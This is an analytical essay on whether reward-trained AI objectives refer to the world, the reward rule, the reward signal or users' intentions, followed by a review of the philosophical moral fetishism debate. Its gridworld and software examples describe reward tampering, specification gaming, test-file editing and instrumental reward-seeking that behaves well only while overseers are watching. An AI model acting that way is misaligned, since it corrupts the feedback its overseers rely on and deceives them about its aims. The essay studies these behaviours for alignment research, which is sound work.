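# Do learned AI objectives refer to the world or to their own reward signal?

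## Reward signals, objectives and two ways of wanting something

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring what it does. The system acts, some process turns the result into a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm changes the system so that it tends to get more reward. Engineers use this method to train game-playing programs, robots and the language models behind chatbots.

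A system trained in this way can come to have an objective, in the sense that it steers towards some result across many different situations, but it is hard to tell which result. Suppose a program earns reward whenever it brings a diamond to a marked area. It might end up aiming for diamonds in that area, whatever the scoring process favours, a high score for its own sake, or whatever the people who set up the scoring want from it. These four aims lead to the same actions as long as the scoring works as planned and the program cannot interfere with it, but to different actions once the scoring changes, the program can tamper with the score, or the people change their minds.

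Since at least 2007, researchers have worried about programs that pursue their own score. They often say such a program "wants reward" or "wants what is rewarded", but both phrases are ambiguous. Philosophers of language developed tools for this kind of ambiguity in sentences about wanting a boat or suspecting that someone is a spy, and the same tools separate the four aims quite precisely.

### Training by reward

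The system that acts is the agent, and everything it acts on is its environment. Time passes in steps. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the old state and the action. Mathematicians call this set-up a Markov decision process. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. In a modern system the policy is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers called weights. One round of training goes like this:

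1. The agent receives information about the state and picks an action according to its policy.
2. The action changes the state of the environment.
3. A reward rule turns information about what happened into a number, the reward signal. The rule can be a short program, another trained model or a person who presses keys.
4. A learning algorithm adjusts the weights, so that actions followed by more reward than usual become more probable and actions followed by less become rarer.

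A good action may not produce reward until later, so the algorithm normally works with the total reward over a period of time, called the return. Many algorithms also train a value function, which estimates the return to expect from each state. Some also train a world model, which predicts the states that will follow an action, so the agent can compare plans before it acts.

Textbooks usually say that the agent's goal is to maximise reward. This describes the training problem, in which the algorithm compares policies by their return. It doesn't specify what, if anything, the trained policy aims at. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can reliably take actions that lead to high reward without representing reward internally.

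A toy example makes the parts easier to tell apart. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, place an agent on a small grid of squares with one diamond, three rocks and a goal area. The agent pushes a diamond or a rock by walking into it from the neighbouring square. At each time step *t* it receives the reward

R_t = (diamonds in the goal area) − (rocks in the goal area).

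A lone diamond in the goal area is therefore worth one point per step. In an episode of 20 steps, an agent that moves the diamond there at step 8 and leaves it collects 13 points, while an agent that does this at step 12 collects 9. A rock next to the diamond cancels the point. So an algorithm that favours higher returns will favour policies that move the diamond quickly and keep the rocks out.

Three things in this little world are easy to run together. There is the intended task, which is what the users want: diamonds in, rocks out. There is the reward rule, the piece of software that counts diamonds and rocks and does the subtraction. And there is the reward signal, the number that actually arrives in the memory register from which the learning algorithm reads it. Everitt and colleagues mark the difference by separating the *intended* reward from the *observed* reward. They write the rule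 with two adjustable parameters:

R_t = θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area).

The intended setting is θ_diamond = +1 and θ_rock = −1, but the setting in the software may differ. In a second version of the gridworld, the rule mistakenly rewards rocks instead of diamonds until the agent visits the user's square and the user corrects it.

The reward signal can diverge from the task at several points. The rule that computes the reward may be wrong, as in the second gridworld. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) call a rule misspecified to the extent that its rewards fail to match its designer's actual preferences. The rule may also be sound but rely on bad information. Ngo and colleagues describe a case in which people watched a robot claw through a camera and rewarded it for grabbing a ball. The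 policy learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp and was rewarded as one. Finally, the rule may compute the right reward, but something else may overwrite it before it reaches the learning algorithm.

Researchers usually call it specification gaming when a system scores well in an unintended way without interfering with the reward process, and reward tampering when it influences the reward rule, the rule's inputs or the rule's output instead of doing the task. The claw is a borderline case, because it can be described either as a trick that the human judges failed to penalise or as interference with what they could see. The mathematics of Markov decision processes doesn't help here, because it assumes that agents can't tamper with reward. The online notes *Finite Markov Decision Processes* repeat the standard convention that the computation of reward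 lies outside the agent and "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily", but nothing guarantees this when the reward is stored in a register in a real computer.

### Desire de re and desire de dicto

The philosopher W. V. Quine supplied the classic example of the ambiguity in "wants what is rewarded". In *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes* (1956), Quine considers the sentence "I want a sloop". A sloop is a sailing boat with one mast. The speaker may have a certain boat in mind, perhaps one she saw in the harbour yesterday. Or she may want no boat in particular, and seek only what Quine calls "relief from slooplessness". Logical notation brings out the difference, with ∃x for "there is some x such that":

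- A particular sloop: ∃x (x is a sloop, and I wish that I have x).
- Any sloop: I wish that ∃x (x is a sloop, and I have x).

Both lines use the same words but differ in scope, which is how much of the sentence falls under "I wish that". When the speaker has a particular boat in mind, "x is a sloop" falls outside the wish. The wish is about that boat, and the person reporting it uses the fact that the boat is a sloop to pick it out. When any sloop will do, "x is a sloop" falls inside the wish and is a condition for satisfying it. Quine called the wish for a particular boat *relational* and the wish for any sloop *notional*. They are now commonly called *de re* ("about the thing") and *de dicto* ("about what is said") desires.

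A change in the facts will usually reveal which desire someone has. Suppose a shipwright adds a second mast to the boat in the harbour, so it is no longer a sloop. A buyer who wanted that particular boat (a desire de re) still wants it, unless having a single mast was part of its appeal. A buyer who wanted any sloop will look elsewhere, though she may not have changed her mind about anything.

Quine was uneasy with the notation for the particular boat, for a reason that matters for machines too. He imagines a man called Ralph, who has several times glimpsed a man in a brown hat behaving suspiciously and takes him for a spy. Ralph has also once seen a respected citizen at the beach, and believes that this citizen is not a spy. Unknown to Ralph, both are the same man, Ortcutt. Ralph believes *of Ortcutt* that he is a spy under one description but not under the other, and it seems wrong that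 a fact about Ralph and Ortcutt should depend on which description a reporter chooses. Quine concluded that "there is some x", placed outside a belief or a wish, cannot simply govern an x inside it, and he replaced the construction with a three-way relation between a person, an object and a property.

An artificial agent could be in Ralph's position. It might know the same memory register under two descriptions, "the number on the display" and "the location at a certain address", and try to raise its value under one description but ignore it under the other.

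Later philosophers have disagreed about how to state the distinction. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction*, Michael Nelson separates three versions. The first depends on scope, as above. The second depends on whether a report stays true when one name for a thing is replaced with another, and the third on whether the report assigns a property to the object itself. Nelson also describes latitudinarianism, a permissive view on which any description that fits an object is enough for a de re attitude about it. If Sally believes on general grounds that whoever is at Disneyland is happy, and Bill is the only person there, then on this view Sally believes of Bill that he is happy, even if she has never heard of him.

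Latitudinarianism would make the distinction useless here. An agent that wants whatever the rule favours would count as wanting diamonds de re for as long as the rule favoured diamonds, just like an agent attached to diamonds. But the two agents would act differently when the rule changed, just as the two buyers do when the boat gets its second mast. That difference in behaviour is what matters, and we can track it without deciding which theory of belief reports is right. It remains even though every desire reaches its object through some representation, an observation that led Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, to doubt that an AI's goals divide cleanly into "direct representations" and "pointers".

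Another kind of attitude concerns the self. In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, Lewis (1979) imagines two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, and neither knows which of the two he is. Since they already know every fact about the world, they must lack knowledge of another kind. Lewis therefore treats beliefs about which person one is as ascribing a property to oneself, and calls them *de se* ("about oneself"). Desires work the same way. If one god wanted to be the god on the tallest mountain, he would want more than for the world to be a certain way.

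What "my reward" refers to depends on who uses the phrase. Suppose two copies of one program run in two gridworlds, one with register A and the other with register B. If the program wants a high number in register A, both copies would try to raise A if they could. If it wants a high number in *my* register, one copy wants to raise A and the other wants to raise B, even though their code is identical.

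### From "what is rewarded" to four objectives

Now take the sentence "the agent wants what is rewarded" and write out its scope in Quine's manner. Here *x* ranges over kinds of outcome, such as diamonds lying in the goal area:

- De re: ∃x (the rule rewards x, and the agent wants x to come about).
- De dicto: the agent wants that ∃x (the rule rewards x, and x comes about).

On the de re reading, "the rule rewards x" is an outside observer's description of the outcome. The agent wants diamonds in the goal area, which the rule rewards, but its objective does not refer to the rule, and it may not know the rule exists. This is the **outcome objective**, which is to want the state of the world that the reward was meant to track.

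On the de dicto reading, being rewarded is part of what the agent wants. Diamonds matter to it only because the reward rule currently favours them. An agent with this **rule objective** wants whatever the rule currently scores highly.

Whether a desire is de re or de dicto depends on the description used. An agent with the outcome objective wants a diamond but no particular one, so its desire is de dicto with respect to the description "a diamond", like the desire for any sloop. The same desire is de re with respect to "what is rewarded", which is the description at issue here.

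The de re reading allows another objective, because the number in the register rises each time a diamond reaches the goal area. The claim that the agent "wants the thing that it got in training" could therefore refer to the diamonds or to the number. If the agent wants the number, it has the **signal objective**, meaning that it wants the reward signal to read high, by whatever means.

The signal objective is thus a desire de re, and its object is a register. Whether a desire is de re or de dicto depends on whether it stays with a particular thing or follows a description, though people new to the distinction often take "de re" to mean caring about the outside world and "de dicto" to mean caring about reward. An agent attached to diamonds and an agent attached to a register both have de re desires, because each stays with its object when the descriptions change. Suppose that engineers reroute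 the feedback so that the learning algorithm reads a new register and ignores the old one. An agent that wants a high number in the old register keeps guarding it, even though it no longer does anything. An agent that wants, de dicto and de se, a high number in whatever register serves as *my reward* switches to the new one. Both have the signal objective in the broad sense, since both want a number to be high.

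The last objective comes from a change of description. Put "what the users want" in the place of "what is rewarded" and read it de dicto, and the result is the **intention objective**: wanting whatever the designers or users want. An agent with this objective may be mistaken about the users. If it believes that they want rocks when they want diamonds, it will push rocks, and its objective is still to do what they want. Better information would correct it, whereas an agent that simply wanted rocks would receive the same information and carry on. (Michael Smith's argument about moral fetishism uses the same pair of readings with "what is right" as the description.)

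Saying that a neural network wants something needs some justification. Ngo and colleagues offer a workable standard, on which a policy plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. Their example is PlaNet, an agent with three learned models, which estimate the present state, predict the next state and predict the reward in a state. PlaNet predicts where many possible sequences of actions would lead and estimates the total reward along each. If its reward model has learned to represent desirable outcomes in the environment, those outcomes count as its goals. A network without such separate models could do something similar implicitly, but Ngo and colleagues leave open how far existing networks do. The four objectives are hypotheses about systems that meet this standard or come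 close to it.

For the gridworld one can write the four objectives as sums. Let D and K be the numbers of diamonds and rocks in the goal area at a time step, and M the number in the register. Let θ_diamond and θ_rock be the settings of the rule at the moment of choice, and let ω_diamond and ω_rock stand for what the users want at that moment, on the same scale. The agent then tries to make one of these totals as large as it can over the steps to come:

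- Outcome objective: the sum of D − K.
- Rule objective: the sum of θ_diamond × D + θ_rock × K.
- Signal objective: the sum of M.
- Intention objective: the sum of ω_diamond × D + ω_rock × K.

In ordinary training the rule has its intended setting, so θ_diamond and ω_diamond are both +1, and θ_rock and ω_rock are both −1. The register holds what the rule computes, so M equals D − K. All four sums are therefore equal, and we can't tell the objectives apart by watching the agent push diamonds, however long we watch.

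### Three test cases

To separate them, we have to break the equalities one at a time. In each case below, the agent is competent and knows what has changed, and the engineers have turned off training so its objective stays the same.

| Objective | (a) The rule changes to favour rocks; users still want diamonds | (b) A switch sets the signal to its maximum; rule and users unchanged | (c) Users come to want rocks; rule unchanged |
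|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Brings diamonds | Brings diamonds | Brings diamonds |
| Rule | Brings rocks | Brings diamonds | Brings diamonds |
| Signal | Brings rocks | Presses the switch | Brings diamonds |
| Intention | Brings diamonds | Brings diamonds | Brings rocks |

Case (a) reverses the two settings of the rule, the same mistake that Everitt and colleagues build into their second gridworld. A diamond in the goal area now loses a point and a rock earns one. The agent with the outcome objective keeps bringing diamonds, because its sum doesn't refer to the rule, and its score falls below zero. The agents with the rule and signal objectives both switch to rocks at once, the first because its objective refers to the rule, and the second because the rule determines the number in the register, which rocks now raise. The agent with the intention objective keeps bringing diamonds because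 the users still want them.

In case (b), a switch in a corner of the grid, once turned on, writes 100 into the register at every step, regardless of where the diamond is. The rule still favours diamonds, but it no longer determines the signal. Only the agent with the signal objective has a reason to use the switch, because it gives 100 points a step and the diamond can bring only one. Once the switch is on, that agent has no reason to touch the diamond again. The agent with the rule objective leaves the switch alone. It wants diamonds in the goal area because the rule scores them highly, and it doesn't value a number that did not come from the rule. The agents with the outcome and intention objectives also bring the diamond, assuming the users would rather have it than a full register.

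The switch in this case writes to the register but does not alter the rule. If it rewrote the rule, it would be harder to say what the agent with the rule objective wants, because it could want high marks from the current rule or from whatever rule is in force later. The calculations above avoid this ambiguity by using the settings in place when the agent chooses. An agent that wanted high marks from the later rule could have reason to arrange for a lenient one. The intention objective has the same ambiguity, since an agent that wants to give people whatever they will want tomorrow could try to make them want something easy. Which designs create such incentives is a large question about tampering.

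In case (c) the software stays the same, but the users now want rocks instead of diamonds, perhaps to build walls. The intention objective therefore leads to rocks. The other three still lead to diamonds: the outcome objective because diamonds are its object, the rule objective because the rule still favours them, and the signal objective because the rule still determines the signal. This case is simplified in treating the users as if they all want the same thing. When designers and users want different things, or users disagree among themselves, "what they want" does not pick out a single outcome, and someone has to decide whose wants count.

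Every pair of objectives differs in at least one case, and all three cases are needed to distinguish every pair. The outcome and rule objectives differ only in case (a), the rule and signal objectives only in case (b), and the outcome and intention objectives only in case (c). More than one case distinguishes each remaining pair. The outcome and signal objectives differ in (a) and (b), the rule and intention objectives in (a) and (c), and the signal and intention objectives in all three.

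Most users would choose the bottom row of the table, at least in these cases, and the top row differs from it in only one cell. The agent's attachment to diamonds makes it resist a faulty rule and ignore a tempting switch, but also makes it ignore a change of plan. An objective that refers to the world therefore does not necessarily serve the people in it.

The cases carry over easily to language models. Suppose a model writes software. The task is to produce a working program, the rule is a set of automatic tests, and the signal is the number of tests passed. An engineer may mistakenly write a test that requires a wrong answer, as in case (a). The model may be able to edit the file that stores the results, as in case (b). Or the customer may ask for a different feature after the tests are written, as in case (c). The process that scores a language model's outputs is usually called the grader.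 Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, use the term *reward-seeking* for the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They contrast this with acting on what the developer intends, and note that the two produce identical outputs whenever the grader rewards what the developer intends. Their contrast is close to the one between the rule and intention objectives, and testing it requires situations that resemble cases (a) and (c), where the two differ.

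Reward-seeking is a broader notion than either the rule objective or the signal objective, as Alexander Meinke, one of the paper's authors, has said in an online discussion of reward-seekers. A model might think of reward as what the grader wants, as what will update its weights, or as the number in a particular memory location, and Meinke did not mean to choose between these. The distinction doesn't matter for many purposes, but it does when the model can write to the memory location directly. A model that cares about the grader's opinion may then behave very differently from one that cares about the number.

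Højmark and colleagues also distinguish a terminal reward-seeker, which treats reward or approval as an end in itself, from an instrumental one, which pursues approval to protect some other objective, for instance to avoid modification. Their definition covers both, but the table covers only terminal objectives, so it could misclassify an instrumental reward-seeker. For example, an agent might want rocks for their own sake and expect the engineers to retrain it if its score drops. Under the original rule it would bring diamonds, and it would look like an agent with the outcome objective until it learned that the engineers had stopped looking at the score. Detecting it would require a further case, in which the rule and the signal continue as before but no longer affect anything the agent cares about.

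A single system may also fall into different rows on different inputs. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a specified range of inputs, so the same model may rely on rough habits about what pleases users when it is in ordinary chat, and reason explicitly about graders on tasks that resemble its training. A system that fell into one row in the gridworld would not necessarily fall into the same row elsewhere.

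### Values that refer to their owner

The intention objective takes its content from people, and people define much of what they want relative to themselves. They want food for themselves, safety for their own children and a good future for "us". It is not obvious what happens to such values when someone copies them into a machine.

Suppose a system learns its values by observing people, and notices that when they worry about suffering, they worry mostly about human suffering. Three readings fit what it has seen. On the de re reading, people care about humans, that particular species. On the de dicto reading, they care about whatever creatures have some further property, such as intelligence or moral sense, and humans are the creatures they know to have it. On the de se reading, they care about their own kind, which happens to be human.

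The three readings of human concern for humans have different consequences when an AI system copies that concern. A system that copies it de re cares about humans. One that copies it de dicto cares about whatever has the property people value in humans, so if AI systems one day have more of that property than humans do, its concern may shift to them without any change in its values. A system that copies it de se cares about its own kind, which means other AI systems. The de se reading is also a plausible account of human values. It would be a remarkable coincidence if people had compared all species on their merits and chosen their own, and evolution readily explains why creatures would favour their own kind.

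How serious the problem is depends on how the system learns. In inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers what someone wants from how they act, the learner models the human as a separate agent. When it sees a woman reach for a biscuit, it concludes that *she* wants a biscuit, and if it acts on that want, it hands her one. Nothing in the method turns "she wants a biscuit" into "I want a biscuit" unless a designer adds a step that does so. But designers often want a system that also understands why she wants the biscuit, can weigh that want against her other aims, and acts well in situations where nobody has shown it what to do. The more a system adopts human reasons as its own, the more often someone has to decide what "I" and "we" should refer to in those reasons. Under the intention objective, they must refer to the people concerned, so that the system pursues what *those people*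 want.

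## The moral fetishism debate

The sentence "a good person wants to do what is right" has the same two readings as "the agent wants what is rewarded". Carbonell (2013), in *De Dicto Desires and Morality as Fetish*, illustrates them with the philosopher James Dreier's example of a woman called Kalista. If Kalista wants to do what is right de re, she wants to do certain acts that are in fact right, such as repaying a loan. If she wants it de dicto, she may have no idea what is right, and mistaken ideas about it would lead her to do wrong.

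Philosophers have argued since the 1990s about which of these desires a good person has. Much of the argument concerns what people do when they change their minds about what is right, so it is relevant to any agent that might learn it was wrong about its reward rule or its users' wishes.

### Smith's argument

Michael Smith began the debate in *The Moral Problem* (1994), as part of an argument about whether moral judgements motivate people by themselves. Internalists believe that anyone who judges an act to be right is necessarily motivated, at least slightly, to do it. Externalists believe that the connection is contingent, so a judgement moves only people who also have a suitable desire. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir supports externalism with the case of Patrick, whom Wallace (2001) describes in a review of her work. Patrick is good at moral reasoning and seems sincere in his conclusions, but shows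 no sign of caring whether he acts on them. Externalists accept that Patrick makes moral judgements without being motivated by them. A strict internalist has to say that he is slightly motivated after all, or that he doesn't really make moral judgements.

Smith defends a milder internalism, which he calls the practicality requirement: if someone judges that it is right to do something in certain circumstances, then either she is motivated to do it in those circumstances or she is practically irrational, for instance because she is weak-willed. His argument against externalism runs roughly like this:

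1. When a good and strong-willed person changes her mind about what is right, her motivation reliably changes to match.
2. Either the new judgement produces the new motivation by itself, or it does so with the help of a desire that she already had.
3. Internalists can say that the judgement does it by itself. In a rational person, judging that an act is right produces a new desire, de re, to do that act.
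4. Externalists need a desire that she already had. It can't be her desire for the particular things she used to think right, because that desire favours the old course of action. So it must be a standing desire, de dicto, to do whatever is right.
5. A person who gets all her moral motivation from this standing desire cares about her friends, honesty and justice only because she believes that it is right to do so.
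6. Good people are not like that, so externalism is false.

Smith's example for the first premise is a voter who is convinced that he should vote for the libertarian party until a friend persuades him that he should vote for the social democrats. If he is good and strong-willed, he will then be motivated to do so. Zhang (2021), in *Why de dicto desires are fetishistic*, points out that the friend could persuade him by showing either that the social democrats would better promote the values he already has or that those values are mistaken. Smith's argument depends on a change in the voter's most fundamental values. If the voter had always wanted prosperity and only learned that the social democrats would bring more of it, his old desire for prosperity would explain his new vote, and an externalist would not need to appeal to a de dicto desire.

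The fifth premise relies on a distinction between derivative and non-derivative concern. A concern is derivative if someone has it only because she wants something else and believes that the two are connected. For example, she might want to catch a train only because she wants to get to Leeds. Smith holds that good people care non-derivatively about the welfare of their children and friends, about honesty, and about people getting what they deserve. He calls it "a fetish or moral vice, not the one and only moral virtue" to care non-derivatively only about doing what one believes to be right.

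Smith draws on Bernard Williams's example of a man who can save only one of two people from drowning, one of them his wife. A moral theorist might want the man to think both that she is his wife and that it is permissible to save one's wife in situations like this. Williams replied that this gives him "one thought too many", and that his wife would hope the first thought was enough. Smith believes that externalists give good people a similar superfluous thought, which comes between them and the things they ought to care about.

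The desire in the fourth premise has to be of a particular kind, as Lillehammer (1997), in *Smith on Moral Fetishism*, makes clear. Compare two desires de dicto:

- Kalista wants that ∃x (x is right, and she does x).
- Kalista wants that, for every x, if x is right, she does x.

One good deed would satisfy the first, so only the second could explain why her motivation keeps up with her judgements. Lillehammer also notices that Smith moves between "what is right" and "what she believes is right". The voter is supposed to be a good man both before and after he changes his mind, yet at least one of his two judgements is false. So Smith must be admiring a direct desire to do the things one believes to be right.

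### Backup desires

Many critics accept that good people care directly about their friends and about justice, but deny that it is a fetish to want what is right de dicto as well. Lillehammer gives three examples. In the first, a man who has always thought that morality demands little comes to believe that it requires him to sacrifice everything he has, perhaps even his life. He has no direct desire to do this, and does it because he wants to do what is right. In the second, a woman who is tired of her husband is tempted to have an affair with someone charming she meets at a party. She thinks it would be wrong because of her husband's feelings, but she is currently indifferent to them, and only her standing desire to do what is right holds her back. In the third, a father discovers that his son is a murderer, who will be executed if the father goes to the police and will get away with it if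 he doesn't. If the father judges that he should go, it is hard to see why goodness would require him to have an underived desire to send his son to his death.

The philosopher Jonas Olson called the desire de dicto a "safety device" because it can provide motivation when direct concern is not enough. *Is De Dicto motivation manifestly a no-go?* (Bosco 2025) retells his example, in which someone invites a self-absorbed friend to a party only because it would be wrong to make him so sad. Bosco adds the example of Sean, who, like Smith's voter, comes to believe that he should vote for the social democrats, though he would be better off financially under the libertarians. Sean votes for the social democrats because he thinks it more important to do what is right, and it would be odd to call this a vice.

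Carbonell thinks Lillehammer concedes too much when he says that we might forgive the man who makes his sacrifice without directly desiring to. Suppose a committed watercolour painter concludes that he is morally required to give up painting. He still wants to paint, and he stops only because he wants to do what is right. Carbonell thinks the painter needs no forgiveness, because a deep commitment is made up of habits, skills and emotions that nobody can switch off at will. If his love of painting vanished as soon as he changed his mind, we would wonder how deep it had been. So good people's direct desires will sometimes lag behind their judgements, and they need another motive in the meantime.

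Smith's use of Williams also looks weak. Williams's husband has two thoughts, one of which is directly about his wife, whereas Smith's fetishist has only the thought about what is right. Carbonell also observes that a wife who wants her husband to love her for herself may not want him to act on that love without reflection. If he had to steer his boat through twenty swimming children to reach her, she might well hope he would also think about whether it was right. Lillehammer and Carbonell both point out that the husband has not changed his mind about anything, so we can learn little from his case about how someone should be motivated after a change in fundamental values.

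The simplest reply, and I think the most damaging, is that a person can have both kinds of desire. David Copp imagines Dena, who cares directly about the well-being and fair treatment of her friends and family, and then also acquires a desire to do whatever is right. It is hard to believe that this new desire makes her a worse person. Svavarsdóttir makes a similar point about externalism in general. As Wallace summarises her view, an externalist can accept that a good person cares non-derivatively about honesty, fairness and the welfare of others, and that someone who begins by helping people because it is right may come to care about them for their own sake. Svavarsdóttir says she would hesitate to hold up as a moral ideal someone who never came to care about people in this way.

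If this is right, Smith's fourth premise may be true, but the fifth does not follow from it. A standing desire to do what is right can explain why the voter's motivation changes without being the source of every moral motive he has. Smith's remaining objection is that the new concern will be derivative for a while after a change in fundamental values, but Lillehammer's and Carbonell's examples make that seem tolerable.

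### A desire to have the right desires

Dreier tries to give the externalist an explanation that avoids the standing desire. Zhang (2021) details the proposal in *Motivational Internalism and the Second-Order Desire Explanation*. Some ends can be reached only by acquiring other ends. For example, a person who wants a rewarding career might take up medicine, and to do this properly she has to come to want her patients to get better. Dreier suggests that ordinary people have such an end, a second-order desire to want whatever they judge to be right. When they come to judge that an act is right, this desire produces a first-order desire to do it.

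Suppose David comes to believe that it is right to stop using chimpanzees in medical research. His second-order desire to have the right desires then gives him a desire to stop. This new desire works by itself from then on, and can lead him to look for substitutes or to try to stop other researchers who use chimpanzees. He wants simply to stop, not to stop *so long as this is right*. Although the new desire came from his second-order desire, he does not want to stop as a means to anything else, so Dreier thinks nobody can call it a fetish.

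Zhang objects that this is no longer externalism. Smith holds that a rational person's desires must be coherent and unified, and that she can sometimes make them so by adding a general desire that explains the specific ones. Someone who likes to take the bus to work, the train to nearby cities and a plane abroad would have more unified desires if she also wanted to travel by the cheapest and most convenient means. Zhang argues that a desire to want what one judges to be right would similarly unify desires to keep promises, treat friends well and avoid hurting people. So rationality requires this second-order desire, and every rational person will be motivated by her moral judgements, which is Smith's internalism.

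I am not convinced by this objection, because it assumes that the person already has several moral desires for the new one to unify, and Patrick has none. Zhang replies that it would be too demanding to suppose that someone who deliberates about morality has no moral desires, but whether such a person is possible is what internalists and externalists disagree about.

Smith's own explanation also has problems. Alexander Miller argued that if it is simply a conceptual truth that rational people are moved by their moral judgements, citing it doesn't explain much. Lillehammer thinks externalists can give an equally easy explanation: we call people good and strong-willed only if their motives follow their judgements, and how this works in each of them is a matter for psychology. He also argues that the practicality requirement makes it always irrational not to be moved by one's moral judgement,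 however terrible the judgement is. Someone who came to think that morality required him to drown disabled babies would be irrational if he felt no inclination to do it. Following one's moral judgements whatever they are looks like another kind of moral fetishism. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) revises part of the background to his argument. He says that his book gave the wrong account of how reason can criticise intrinsic desires, and looks for a better one in the nature of agency.

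### Wanting to find out what is right

The desire de dicto can substitute for direct concern, but it may also have a role that direct concern cannot fill. Carbonell mentions a voter who has to decide whether to support a higher minimum wage and knows that economists who care about the poor disagree about it. The voter has no direct desire to vote either way, but she reads up on the subject because she wants to do the right thing.

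A desire de re to help the poor might be enough for this voter, since her question is only how to help them. The harder cases concern underived moral beliefs, which a person does not base on any further moral principle. Aboodi, in *Why Good People Reevaluate Underived Moral Beliefs?*, argues that it is sometimes appropriate to re-examine such beliefs, and that good people therefore want to act in accordance with the moral truth, whatever it is. For example, a political leader might have to make an important decision next week. The right choice depends on whether equality is valuable in itself, as she has always believed, and tomorrow afternoon is her only chance to think about it. She is more curious about whether states can own land on the Moon, but that question makes no difference to anything she has to do.

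Her love of equality gives her no reason to begin an open-minded inquiry that might lead her to give it up. Curiosity doesn't help either, since it would lead her to think about the Moon instead. But wanting to make the right decision next week, whatever that turns out to be, gives her good reason to think about equality tomorrow afternoon. This de dicto desire does more than fill in for a missing de re desire, because no desire of hers for equality, happiness or any other particular value would lead her to the right question at the right time.

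In *The wrong time to aim at what's right*, Aboodi allows that the de dicto desire to do what is right can be less virtuous than another motive for the same act, but only because of the circumstances. A spontaneous response, such as love for one's wife, may be better in some situations. The desire to do what is right may also have practical disadvantages, for example when someone is drowning and there is no time to deliberate about what is right.

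### Is rightness worth caring about?

Zhang defends Smith's accusation without assuming that the desire de dicto is a person's only moral motive. Zhang starts from R. Jay Wallace's definition of a fetish as giving interest and attention to something that does not in itself deserve them. For example, Bob collects shoes and treats them as romantic companions, and he would still have a shoe fetish if he also cared about other things. Likewise, Zhang argues, if rightness itself is not worth caring about, Dena's concern for it is a fetish even though she also cares directly about her friends.

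Zhang argues that rightness can't be a good person's reason for acting. The argument relies on a principle found in Christine Korsgaard and Philip Stratton-Lake, that the reason why a good person does a right act is the same as the reason why the act is right. If a kind person helps a stranger because the stranger is in need, then the stranger's need is what makes it right to help. Suppose that a good person also helps because helping is right. By the same principle, the rightness of the act would be one of the things that make it right, which is absurd. Howard (2021) makes a related observation in *Moral Fetishism and a Third Desire for What's Right*. Being tall means having enough height, but tallness doesn't itself have a height. If rightness is only a measure of how strongly moral reasons support an act, a person who desires rightness desires the measure rather than what it measures.

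Carbonell had already questioned this argument's assumption that rightness merely sums up other reasons. She compares a positive blood test with a student's final grade. The test result shows that certain antibodies are present, but gives a doctor no reason for treatment beyond the antibodies themselves. The grade also reflects the teacher's decision about how much each exam and essay should count. If rightness is like the grade, it may add something to the individual reasons. She also discusses T. M. Scanlon's view that a wrong act is one we can't justify to other people, and Stephen Darwall's view that it is one for which they can hold us to account. Either feature looks like a further reason against the act.

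Even if rightness is like the blood test, Zhang's conclusion seems too strong. A patient who doesn't know which antibodies to worry about is sensible to care about the result, because a positive result means that something that matters is present. The political leader is in the same position with respect to equality. Zhang shows at most that rightness should not be an extra item on a person's list of reasons, but someone who is unsure what belongs on the list still needs a way to aim at the correct list.

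Howard shares some of Smith's misgivings about the desire de dicto, and he also thinks the desire de re is not enough. Kant described a shopkeeper who charges everyone a fair price, but only because a reputation for honesty is good for business. The shopkeeper wants to treat his customers honestly, which is in fact right, so he wants to do what is right de re, yet he is not a model of virtue.

Howard therefore proposes a third reading, which the linguist Janet Fodor discovered in other sentences. Suppose that a Big Kahuna burger is, by definition, a burger with pineapple and hibiscus sauce. Jules tries one, loves the combination, and now wants any burger that has it. He wants a Big Kahuna burger in the sense that he wants that *kind* of burger. His desire isn't de re in the usual sense, because he has no particular burger in mind, and it isn't de dicto, because he doesn't think of what he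 wants as a Big Kahuna burger. Howard calls this the non-specific reading. He adds the condition that the features that make something a member of the kind must also explain why the person wants it. A person wants what is right in this sense if she is drawn to right acts by the features that make them right, such as fairness or honesty. The shopkeeper fails the condition, because he is drawn to honesty by its effect on his takings. Howard admits that the condition is controversial, but it captures rather well what is wrong with the shopkeeper.

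The debate has continued since then without agreement. Lerm (2024), in *What is moral fetishism?*, distinguishes four things the accusation of fetishism might mean and concludes that none of them applies to Kant's view, on which an act has moral worth if the person does it because it is right. Bosco asks whether we make the same accusation outside morality. Her character Haley wants to eat whatever is healthy, and relies on doctors and dietitians to tell her what that is. Smith's view seems to imply that she ought to care directly about the features that make food healthy, such as being rich in vitamins. But these features are unreliable guides, since leafy vegetables high in vitamin K are good for most people but bad for someone on the blood thinner warfarin. Haley seems sensible, and someone who cares about spirulina for its own sake seems more like the fetishist.

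By 2026 the accusation of fetishism was being made against the very desires it was meant to protect, namely desires for the features that make acts right. On the new argument, someone who wants to do an act only insofar as it is fair is as detached from that particular act as someone who wants to do it only insofar as it is right. If so, fetishism is no reason to prefer caring about those features over caring about rightness itself. This would presumably be a problem for Howard's proposal too, since it relies on such features. One could also conclude that the accusation proves too much. Smith himself named honesty, justice and equality among the things that good people care about, and if caring about those is a fetish, it is hard to see why fetishism would be a fault.

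### From people to artificial agents

These philosophers are writing about people, so applying their arguments to machines is an inference. The change test in Smith's first premise carries over most directly. It checks whether someone's motivation changes when her belief about what is right changes. An experimenter could run the same test by changing what a machine believes about its reward rule or its users. In the gridworld cases, the rule or the users' wishes actually changed, but an agent would act the same way if it only believed they had. Researchers have begun to test language models this way, by changing what a model believes about its grader.

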